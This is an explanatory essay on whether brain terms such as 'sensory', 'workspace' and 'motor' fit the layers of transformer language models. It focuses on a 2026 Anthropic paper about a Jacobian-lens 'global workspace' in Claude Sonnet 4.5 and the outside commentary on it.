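# Describing neural network layers as sensory, integrative and motor: what the evidence supports

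## Sensory, association and motor: the words and the networks they are applied to

Neuroscientists traditionally divide the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into sensory areas that receive input, motor areas that drive movement, and association areas that combine information in between. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed these words. An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of steps, or layers, whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on data. Researchers call the early layers "sensory" and the late layers "motor", and they give the middle layers names like "workspace" or "reasoning cortex".

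*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2026, calls the last few layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the "motor" regime. In one demonstration, the researchers told the model to count to five and introspect deeply, and it counted to five. They then applied their Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly a layer's activity tends, averaged over many texts, to make the model produce them. At many layers, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the list switched to the token the model was about to output.

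The Anthropic researchers measured a list of words and the depth at which the list changes. Calling the late layers "motor" adds a comparison with the strip of cortex that drives the muscles, and a reader may well conclude that these layers carry out a decision which other layers have already made. For every such word, the question is how much of what it adds the evidence supports. That question is about function, and answering it doesn't require settling whether any network is conscious, on which the researchers take no position.

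### The division of the cortex

Signals from the eyes reach a patch of cortex at the back of the head, signals from the ears reach a patch near the ears, and signals from the skin reach a strip that runs down the side of the brain from the crown. The primary motor cortex lies just in front of this strip. Its cells send signals towards the spinal cord, and a weak electric current applied to one point on it makes one part of the body move.

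Most of the human cortex is neither sensory nor motor. Anatomists named this part association cortex because they thought it combined information from the separate senses. Damage there can impair recognition, speech or planning in people who still see and move normally.

The scheme suggests that the brain takes in information, combines it, and then produces action. People who describe neural networks in these terms mostly borrow this sequence, not the anatomy, though neuroscientists dispute how closely the brain itself follows it.

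### How a transformer works

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which the network keeps at each token position and which every layer reads from and adds to. If h(l) is the stream at one position on entry to layer l, then

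h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For each position, the layer computes weights for that position and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer then uses them to average vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a large weight from "it" to "trophy" would copy information about the trophy to the position of "it".

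The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a function that flattens negative values towards zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return a vector of the stream's length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the units, or neurons. In the standard design, the layer adds the attention term before the MLP takes its input. If A is attention and M is the MLP, the full update, leaving out some rescaling, is h(l+1) = h(l) + A(h(l)) + M(h(l) + A(h(l))).

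At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The program uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Since layers only ever add, the formula unrolls into a plain sum:

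h(final) = h(0) + (everything layer 0 added) + (everything layer 1 added) + … + (everything the last layer added)

An early layer's contribution stays in that sum to the end unless a later layer cancels it, so it can affect the output without being processed by the middle layers. This fits poorly with the idea of a relay from sensory to association to motor layers.

A transformer is also unlike the cortex, where one area can influence another only if nerve fibres connect them, so anatomists can learn something about an area's job from its wiring. All of a transformer's layers share one stream, and the wiring is the same at every depth. The Anthropic researchers themselves acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors.

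The network also lacks the feedback found in the cortex, where areas exchange signals in both directions. In a forward pass, layer 30 cannot influence layer 10. A late layer can influence early layers only by affecting which token is chosen, once the program feeds that token back in.

In a nervous system, input and output are different kinds of event, such as light reaching a retina and a muscle contracting. A language model takes in tokens and puts out tokens, and the output of one step is part of the input of the next. Some models, including GPT-2, even use the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. Models that accept images convert them into vectors and put those into the same stream. So researchers can't call a layer sensory or motor because of the kind of signal it handles, the way they can call an optic nerve sensory. They have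 to base the label on the layer's position or on something they have measured about its processing.

### When the designer assigned the roles

The use of these words for artificial networks is nearly as old as the field. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a hypothetical machine for recognising visual patterns and named its parts after the nervous system. A "retina" of sensory points, each on or off, connects to association units. An association unit adds up its excitatory signals, subtracts the inhibitory ones and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, three excitatory signals and one inhibitory signal make the unit fire, and a second inhibitory signal stops it.

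The fuller version of the machine has two banks of these units. Each unit in the "projection area" takes its input from a cluster of neighbouring points on the retina, and each unit in the "association area" takes its input from places scattered at random across the projection area. Both names come from neuroanatomy, where "projection area" commonly meant the cortex that receives signals from the senses. The response units come last, and each inhibits the units that feed the others, so that only one response becomes active.

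Rosenblatt defined a "response" as any distinguishable state of the organism, with or without muscular activity, so the firing of a cluster of cells inside the brain would count. His response units are therefore less "motor" than the diagram suggests at first glance. They also have connections back to the association units, a kind of feedback that a transformer's forward pass lacks. Learning in the perceptron changed how strongly association units affected the responses, but not how the areas were arranged.

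Two decades later, Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, matched the types of cell in his network to types of cell in the brain. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded from the visual cortex of cats and distinguished simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle, from complex cells, which still respond if the edge or bar shifts somewhat. They proposed that such cells form a hierarchy in the visual system. Fukushima built three pairs of layers on top of a 16-by-16 grid of artificial photoreceptors. The first layer in each pair holds "S-cells", which correspond to simple cells or their more elaborate relatives, and the second holds "C-cells", which correspond to complex ones. In a diagram, he lined up the layers with the stages of the visual system and labelled the earlier stages "visual area" and the later ones "association area".

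He then presented the digits 0 to 4 to the network, twenty times each, at random positions and without labels. By the end, each digit produced a response in just one cell of the last layer, wherever the digit appeared on the grid.

The neocognitron learned its features through training, which altered the connections into the S-cells, but it did not learn its division of labour. Fukushima fixed the connections from S-cells to C-cells in advance so that a C-cell would respond whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood did, and this wiring produces the tolerance for shifts in position. He offered the neocognitron only as a working hypothesis, noting that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy does not hold in its original form because some fibres skip the simple cells and run straight to the complex ones.

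A transformer's designers don't assign such roles to its layers. They stack copies of one block, which consists of an attention step and an MLP step, and the differences between layer 5 and layer 50 come from training. Rosenblatt could hardly be wrong when he called something an association unit, because he was specifying his own design, but someone who calls a layer of Claude "motor" is guessing at what training has produced and may be wrong.

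### What a borrowed word can claim

How big a guess it is to call a layer "motor" depends on what the speaker means. Sometimes "motor layers" is only a label for the last few layers, which leaves nothing to test, though readers will still read more into the word. More often it expresses an analogy, which Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements. Here, the late layers are related to the next token as the motor cortex is related to the muscles. The strongest claim is that the two systems share a mechanism and get their results by the same kind of computation, which is roughly what Fukushima hoped for his S-cells and C-cells.

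Anthropic draws a functional analogy between Claude and the brain. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a limited store whose contents are sent to many specialised processes. According to one theory, this broadcast makes information consciously accessible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that some of Claude's internal representations play many of the same roles as this workspace, but that the model shares only some of the architecture the theory ascribes to the brain.

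An analogy becomes an argument when someone infers something from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that accepted similarities between two systems support, with varying strength, the conclusion that they are similar in some further respect. In *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse separated the parts of such an argument, using the comparison of a gas with billiard balls as her example. The positive analogy consists of the properties the two are known to share, such as motion and impact. The negative analogy includes colour, which billiard balls have and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody yet knows whether the two share. Hesse thought this was the valuable part because it yields new predictions.

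For "motor" layers, the positive analogy is that they come at the end of the sequence and, in Anthropic's demonstration, their contents are tied to the output about to be produced. The negative analogy is that the network has no muscles and receives no signals back from a moving limb. Much of the interest is in the neutral part. A person with damage to the motor cortex may know what they want to do and be unable to do it. Would damage to the late layers likewise leave the model's "decision" intact and spoil only its expression? Do the late layers contain anything like the orderly map of the body along the motor strip? The word "motor" is useful for suggesting these experiments, but it isn't evidence of how they would turn out.

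Similarity alone also counts for little. Late layers resemble the motor cortex in coming last, but so does the last item in any sequence. Hesse required, in addition to similarity, that the properties within each system be causally connected, which gives some reason to expect that systems sharing some properties will also share a further one.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, raised a version of this worry in computer science. He criticized programmers for giving their routines names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that such a programmer is begging the question "until proven innocent" and is likely to mislead himself before anyone else. He proposed calling the routine "G0034" instead and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it implements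 some part of understanding.

Mitchell argues that such names mislead the public and can also shape, without their noticing, how experts think about their own systems, even though specialists may know that the names are shorthand. She makes the same complaint about the names of tests. A program that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" dataset has only been shown to do better on that dataset, and programs sometimes do so by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

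Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies this warning to "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. These models work, and one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but a system's success is weak evidence that a part of it does what its name suggests. Researchers at New York University found that strings of meaningless dots could serve in place of the intermediate text, and a group at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the written steps in openly available models had minimal causal effect on the answer.

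Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that AI and the brain and cognitive sciences borrow terms from each other. They list "neuron", "synapse" and "sensory processing" (what a network's early layers do to input data) among the terms AI has borrowed. The brain and cognitive sciences, in turn, have taken "circuit", "channel", "encoding" and "decoding". If neuroscientists already describe the brain as a device that encodes and decodes signals, a network will resemble that description before anyone measures how similar networks and brains are.

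Floridi and Nobre's main example is "attention", which in psychology covers the ways a brain prioritises some signals over others to guide behaviour, and in a transformer refers to the weighted average described above. They consider the similarities superficial and negligible. They base this on a comparison of definitions rather than an experiment, so their paper is better evidence of a general risk than of a mistake in any particular case.

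"Horsepower" is a borrowed word that does no harm. James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who owned horses, so he measured the work of a horse turning a mill and arrived at 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, or 550 per second. The word doesn't mislead people about engines because it has a definition that anyone can check without a horse. "Motor layer" would be just as harmless if it had a definition that could be checked without the biological comparison.

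### Terms for the evidence

Some of the methods that could supply such a definition show only what information a network contains. In one of them, researchers train a simple classifier or regression, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe at layer 10 correctly identifies whether the subject of a sentence is plural 95% of the time, then that information is present at layer 10, but the network may not use it.

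The same caution applies to selectivity. A unit is selective when it responds more strongly to one kind of input than to another, such as when its average activation is 2.0 on French text and 0.2 on English. But its outgoing weights could be so small that the rest of the network would run the same without it.

To test whether a network uses certain parts, researchers remove or overwrite the activity of those parts and see which abilities suffer. This is called an ablation, or lesion. Setting units to zero can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and its performance may drop for that reason alone, so researchers often substitute each unit's average activity. They also need a control, such as ablating an equal number of randomly chosen units.

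Functional specialisation means that a part contributes more to one kind of task than to others. It comes in degrees. Modularity is the stronger claim that the system divides into parts that each do their own job, and that damaging or changing any one of them leaves the rest largely unchanged. Researchers often present evidence for specialisation as evidence for modularity.

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage on the mind, prize a pattern called the double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms task 1 more than task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. Here is an invented example, with scores in per cent correct:

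| | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90 | 90 |
| Part A ablated | 50 | 85 |
| Part B ablated | 88 | 60 |
| Same number of random units ablated | 87 | 88 |

Removing part A lowers the arithmetic score by 40 points and the grammar score by 5. Removing part B lowers arithmetic by only 2 points and grammar by 30, so a general sensitivity to damage does not explain the arithmetic loss from removing part A. The random row shows that the number of units removed does not explain the losses either.

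Points lost on different tasks are hard to compare, though. Suppose the grammar test offers two choices, so guessing scores 50, while guessing at arithmetic scores about 0. The 30 points lost in grammar are then three quarters of the distance from the full score down to guessing, while the 40 points lost in arithmetic are less than half of the corresponding distance. Comparing losses within each column of the table is more reliable. Losing A lowers the arithmetic score more than losing B does, and the reverse is true for grammar. Changing the scale of the scores would not alter this.

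Even so, the table does not establish modularity, because a network in which every unit serves both tasks in varying proportions could produce the same numbers.

### Five questions for every case

1. What did the researchers measure? A readout from a probe, a difference in selectivity and a drop in performance after ablation are different findings, and the same borrowed word can sit on top of any of them.

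2. Did they measure it independently of the name? If "motor" means "late", then the discovery that the motor layers come last is no discovery. McDermott's test is useful here: call the part G0034 and see what is left.

3. Did an intervention with a control confirm it? Damage to almost any large part of a network will do some harm, so the comparison with random or matched damage carries most of the weight.

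4. Does the result hold in other models? Training produces the roles, and a different training run, size or design may produce different ones.

5. Does anything follow from the word that would not follow from a neutral description? "In the last few layers the readout switches to the next token" is a neutral description. "Motor" is worth having if it leads to a further prediction, such as a particular pattern of damage, and the prediction turns out to be right.

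## Claude's layers divided into sensory, workspace and motor bands

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic, divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band and a late "motor" band. The workspace runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92, with layers numbered by percentage of the network's depth. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so a change first seen at layer 38 could have happened anywhere after layer 33.

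Nearly all the evidence for the division comes from one tool, the Jacobian lens, so what the three names can mean depends on what the lens measures.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers wanted to find activity that disposes the model to produce a particular word at some point, even if not immediately. A change to one number in the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is tiny, its effect is proportional to its size, so a table of ratios, called a Jacobian, describes the whole effect. The table has one entry for each pair of a changed number and an affected number.

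The ratios vary from text to text, so the researchers average them:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers positions t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h at layer l, they multiply it by J(l), rescale the result, multiply by the matrix W that gives every token a score, and turn the scores into probabilities. The steps after J(l) are the same ones the model uses to produce its output.

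lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h))

Here is an invented network whose stream holds only two numbers. Raising the first number at layer 50 by 1 raises the first final number by 2 and lowers the second by 1. Raising the second number at layer 50 by 1 raises only the second final number, also by 1. The activation (3, 1) then becomes (6, −2). If the network scores "spider" by the first final number and "ant" by the second, the lens ranks "spider" first, with a score of 6 to −2 (leaving out the rescaling). Working backwards gives a layer 50 direction of (2, 0) for "spider" and (−1, 1) for "ant". The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors, and each layer has one for every token in the vocabulary.

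Averaging across texts is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the activity's effect in any one text. But if some activity makes a word more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half, the two effects cancel and the lens shows nothing.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore allow only small mixtures. A layer's J-space consists of every weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights and k usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a real activation is the nearest such sum.

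This component is small. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random directions would explain. Many of the 25 correspond to near-synonyms or members of one category. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words appear at once across the middle band, and only one or two at any single layer.

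The researchers can also use the lens to edit activations. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how much of each word's J-lens vector an activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Three blocks of layers

To look for bands, the researchers compared how the J-lens vectors are arranged at different layers. For one layer, they tabulate how similar each vector is to each other one: "dog" to "cat", "dog" to "Tuesday", and so on. They then compare the tables of two layers using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. In its standard form,

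CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where K and L are the two tables after subtracting their row and column averages, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the words in the same way and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together makes no difference, because their similarities to one another stay the same.

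Comparing every pair of layers this way gives a grid of similarity scores. In Sonnet 4.5, the grid has three blocks along its diagonal, and layers within a block resemble each other more than they resemble layers outside it. The first block covers roughly the first third of the network, the second is a long one in the middle, and the third is a small one at the end.

Here, CKA compares the lens vectors, which the researchers computed once for each layer from averaged derivatives. It doesn't compare the model's activity on any particular text. The blocks therefore show that the average relation between a layer and the output changes at two depths, but they don't show what the layers on either side of those depths do.

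Four other statistics change at about the same depths. The first is how often the lens's top words include the token the model predicts next. The second is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few words score far above the rest. The third is persistence, which is how often the top word at one position is still on top a few positions later, compared with when the positions are shuffled. The fourth is dimensionality, the share of the stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

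| | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After about layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Small | Large | Somewhat larger still |

The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because if the lens returned only noise in the early layers, the match with the next token, the kurtosis and the persistence would all be low there. The researchers acknowledge that the early pattern could be an artefact of the lens.

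In one small check that did not use the lens, the researchers used only the model's weights to measure how strongly the output directions of MLP neurons connect to the next layer's attention weights. The connection rises moderately above its baseline around the start of the middle band and drops back soon after. This suggests that something changes there, but not what changes.

### Blended country names

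A better check comes from global workspace theory. The theory predicts a sudden, self-amplifying change in brain activity, called ignition, when a faint image crosses the threshold of awareness. An image at the threshold should either trigger ignition or not, rather than produce a half-strength response.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work before publication. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three replies. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, wrote in their first draft that Anthropic had not demonstrated ignition and proposed presenting stimuli at graded strengths. Anthropic later added a related experiment.

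The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. If e(A) and e(B) are the vectors with which the network represents the two names at its input, the blend is

(1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

so α = 0 gives country B and α = 1 gives country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer they then measured how far the activation had moved along the straight line from its pure-B value to its pure-A value. This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by construction, and it makes no use of the J-lens.

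In the early layers, the activation shifted roughly in proportion to α, so a blend with 30% of country A produced an activation about 30% of the way toward country A's. From around layer 38, the activation stayed near one end or the other and switched between them at some threshold value of α.

The change is slightly more gradual than "from layer 38" suggests. In a supplementary analysis, the increase in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90% falls steeply over roughly layers 21 to 42, so a good part of the sharpening happens inside the band called sensory. The J-space component switches somewhat more sharply than the rest of the activity and settles earlier. With the most ambiguous blends, its trials had split into two clear groups by about halfway through the network, while the rest of the activity still had many trials in the middle.

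This is some of the best evidence for a real transition in the first half of the network, partly because it tested a prediction of the theory that could have failed. But it tests a choice between two strong inputs. Dehaene and Naccache had asked about a single input that grows from weak to strong, which would show whether weak content stays out of the workspace. Many networks that sort inputs into categories would probably also settle on one of two countries at some depth, with or without a workspace.

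### Editing and removing the contents

Most of the other evidence for the workspace comes from interventions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps changed the answer to the expected one in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

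Swapping the animal vector (such as "spider") takes effect earlier in the network than swapping the number vector (such as "8"), by a median of about 17 percent. If swapping animals changed the answer because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", the two swaps should work at the same depths.

To test whether any representation of the missing concept would have worked as well, the researchers also built one without the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component, typically 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space component fixed so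 that the concept could not re-enter it. This is a good control because the larger part of the representation had the smaller effect.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. When "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, and number swaps in none of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

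Other tasks are unaffected. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, since removing those would have damaged the output directly. They tried three strengths, which differed in how many layers they covered, and ran fourteen tasks:

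- Five tasks hardly suffered even at the heaviest setting: multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- Seven suffered badly and ended up well below the undamaged Haiku 4.5: decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets.
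- The remaining two used the same school mathematics problems. The model lost much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

The researchers conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning and that shallower processing can do without it. But how well a task holds up could also depend on whether the model has to come up with its own words. All five of the robust tasks let it choose from given options or copy from a text, while the seven fragile ones require it to produce its own words. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that lead to words, and sparing the ten most likely next tokens doesn't protect a word the model would have produced several tokens later. The targeted swaps support the researchers' interpretation, as does the mathematics result, since writing down intermediate steps should help only if the damage affects the model's ability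 to hold them. But translation and trivia aren't obvious examples of reasoning, and the fourteen tasks alone don't show which interpretation is right.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely" and reports that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Both descriptions go well beyond the experiment, which removed ten vectors per position and caused seven of fourteen scores to collapse.

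The last intervention concerned broadcasting. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average and copies its own kind of information between positions. The researchers scored the middle band's heads by how strongly and faithfully they copy J-lens vectors, then set the outputs of the top 1%, the "broadcast heads", to zero. For comparison, they did the same to equally large random sets of heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained with the broadcast heads off, against 86% for the random sets. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, against 2%.

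Some drop in the readout is expected because the researchers chose the broadcast heads for carrying what the lens reads, so a change in behaviour is more informative. In one experiment, they planted a word by adding its J-lens vector while the model read the user's message, then asked the model what it had detected. The model reported the planted word at a rate of 0.54 with its heads intact and 0.09 with the broadcast heads removed. Removing random heads instead did not lower the rate.

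### Is the late band motor?

The label "motor" is based on the match between the lens readout and the next token. Some of this match is inevitable in any network that predicts tokens, because the lens estimates what the remaining layers will do. Towards the end, there is little left to do, so J(l) approaches the identity matrix and the readout approaches the model's actual output. The researchers discovered where this happens in Sonnet 4.5, and that it happens quickly.

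The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that if a workspace consists of activity that disposes the model to say words, the last layers should belong to it more than any others. He says they are excluded only because the researchers decided not to count readouts that mostly match the output. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of boundary is "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition that separates workspace from motor representations. They also note that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band.

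The researchers' own experiments suggest that preparation for output begins well before layer 92. They gave the model sentences that imply something without naming it. For one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, they asked it to name either the country or a different one, and they removed the J-lens vector for "France". Removing it at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, which they take to mean that these layers represent an intention to output the word. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming the country, but the model failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Judging by the effects of removal, layers 75 to 92 look fairly motor, although the scheme counts them as workspace.

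In one arithmetic example, the late layers don't seem to be carrying out a decision that earlier layers finished making. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks 21 first at around layer 71 and 42 first about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranks first only in the final layers, and replacing it with another number affects the output only when done in the last few layers.

The paper does define "motor" without comparing anything to muscles, though the definition applies to smaller parts than layers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity down into many recurring patterns called features. They take the cases where a feature is most active and count it as motor if, in more than 10% of them, the token that actually comes next is among the ten tokens the feature most promotes. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but anyone can apply the test to another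 model. A layer could then be more or less motor depending on its share of such features, without needing a border at 92.

### Is the middle band a workspace?

In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement work in parallel and mostly in isolation. The workspace connects them, and its current contents influence what enters it next. In the neuronal version of the theory, cells with long fibres sustain the selected information through loops of activity. These cells are most common in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the parts of the temporal cortex that handle later, more abstract processing.

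The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see a close resemblance between the J-space and the brain's workspace, and call the discovery a landmark. The model can report the J-space's few contents and use them in many later operations, while routine processing goes on without them. They also list many differences. The brain's workspace probably depends on dedicated cells, while the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry everything else. They first thought its capacity was too high, since people hold only three or four items in working memory, but the later finding of one or two unrelated words per layer reduces the gap. A forward pass also has no loops, though they suggest that successive layers could stand in for successive moments in the brain, and that the model gets a loop of sorts when it reads its own output.

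The researchers also predicted that a limited workspace should make two tasks interfere. In a further experiment, the model copied out a sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on two other things. Two ideas, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, shared positions in the text about as often as chance would predict. An idea and a calculated answer shared positions far less often, at a rate of 0.09 against 0.29 in a shuffled control. The interference was mild, with the answer ranking first somewhere in the readout in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only extra task and in 72% when there was a second one.

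In another invited reply, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long divide the claim into three. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. They think the paper strongly supports this. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. They see signs of a single stream but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it. That would require specialised modules for the workspace to connect, and the Anthropic researchers say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules. Butlin and his colleagues don't object to the word "workspace", but they consider the case for the structure behind it inconclusive.

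Their doubt about the stream applies to the evidence of broadcasting. At the peak, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, while it amplifies the output directions of individual neurons barely more than random ones. But the lens picks out directions because they have large effects later on, so we should expect them to be influential even if each acts by a different route. The broadcast heads would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, and each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space. The researchers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and according to the theory, that selection is much of what makes a workspace.

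The interventions therefore support the claim that the J-space holds a small set of intermediate results that the model can reuse and report, and this claim needs no neuroscience. But "workspace" has come to mean whole layers as well as the J-space. More than 90% of the variance in layers 38 to 92 lies outside the J-space, including whatever keeps the Spanish fluent and the grammar correct. It would be more accurate, though clumsier, to call these "layers in which the J-space is active" than to call them "the workspace".

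### Is the early band sensory?

The case for "sensory" is the weakest of the three. It rests mainly on the lens producing little readable output before layer 38, but a lack of readable output is not evidence that a layer does perceptual work.

The researchers give two possible explanations, both compatible with the block structure. The early layers may do low-level processing that the model could not put into words. Or they may contain content the model could put into words, but in a form that the averaged Jacobian fails to capture because these layers are so far from the output.

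The second possibility is worth taking seriously because changing the instrument has already moved the boundary. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J(l) and applies the model's final scoring step directly to the middle of the network. It starts to give useful readings of intermediate steps at around layer 62. On one prompt where the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", the logit lens shows fragments like "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. Someone using only the logit lens might have put the end of the "sensory" band more than halfway through the model, and with a better lens than the J-lens, that boundary might fall before layer 38.

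The early layers are partly readable with the J-lens, so "empty until layer 38" is too strong. In the experiment with blended countries, the country names began to appear after only a few layers when the input was unambiguous. This is unsurprising, because the country was the word at that position.

To call the early layers "sensory", researchers would need positive evidence that they play a perceptual role. They might show that damage to these layers stops the model from joining the pieces of a word or a name, while a model given the finished result at layer 38 carries on normally. Neel Nanda, who wrote the third reply and leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, describes a process of the right kind. To recall Michael Jordan's sport, a model first combines the information that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one was "Michael". But he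 also describes the model looking up facts about Jordan at that same token, before it is clear which fact the sentence will need, and looking up facts is not really perception. Without a test that separates such steps by depth, the measurements support only the description "the layers before the lens becomes readable".

### Do other models have the blocks?

The Anthropic researchers checked their key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the clear three-block pattern comes from Sonnet 4.5. They write that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the larger ones, and that sampling only some layers makes the boundaries between blocks look sharper than they are.

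Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model from another company. He is persuaded that models have what he calls a "cognitive space", where they keep intermediate values during a forward pass. He had expected this, since a network that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in several steps has to store the 7 somewhere, and it is efficient for many parts of the network to share one format. He takes no strong position on whether this space resembles a global workspace. He has reservations about the paper's more detailed claims on the space's structure, which include the layer bands, and suspects that some will not hold in other models. On some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the control that separated the two in Claude may not separate them everywhere.

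Hoel presents an early analysis, by someone at the company Prime Intellect, of the blocks in a range of openly available models, apparently using Anthropic's published code. It shows no sharp division into three. Some models have no clear blocks and others have too many. Hoel warns that it is not an exact replication and that he doesn't want to rely on it heavily. He still considers the blocks one of the few parts of the argument that the method did not build in, because the researchers calculate the lens separately for each layer and nothing forces neighbouring layers to agree. If the blocks are missing from other models that reason in several steps, they can't be necessary for that kind of reasoning.

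A lack of block structure would weaken the case for the map of layers more than the case for the J-space, because a model could keep reusable intermediate results in its residual stream and phase them in and out gradually, with no borders between layers. Nanda's results on Qwen bear on whether a model keeps such results, and the open-model analysis bears on whether there are borders, so both could be right.

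## Copying, skipping and reordering layers: the "reasoning cortex" claim

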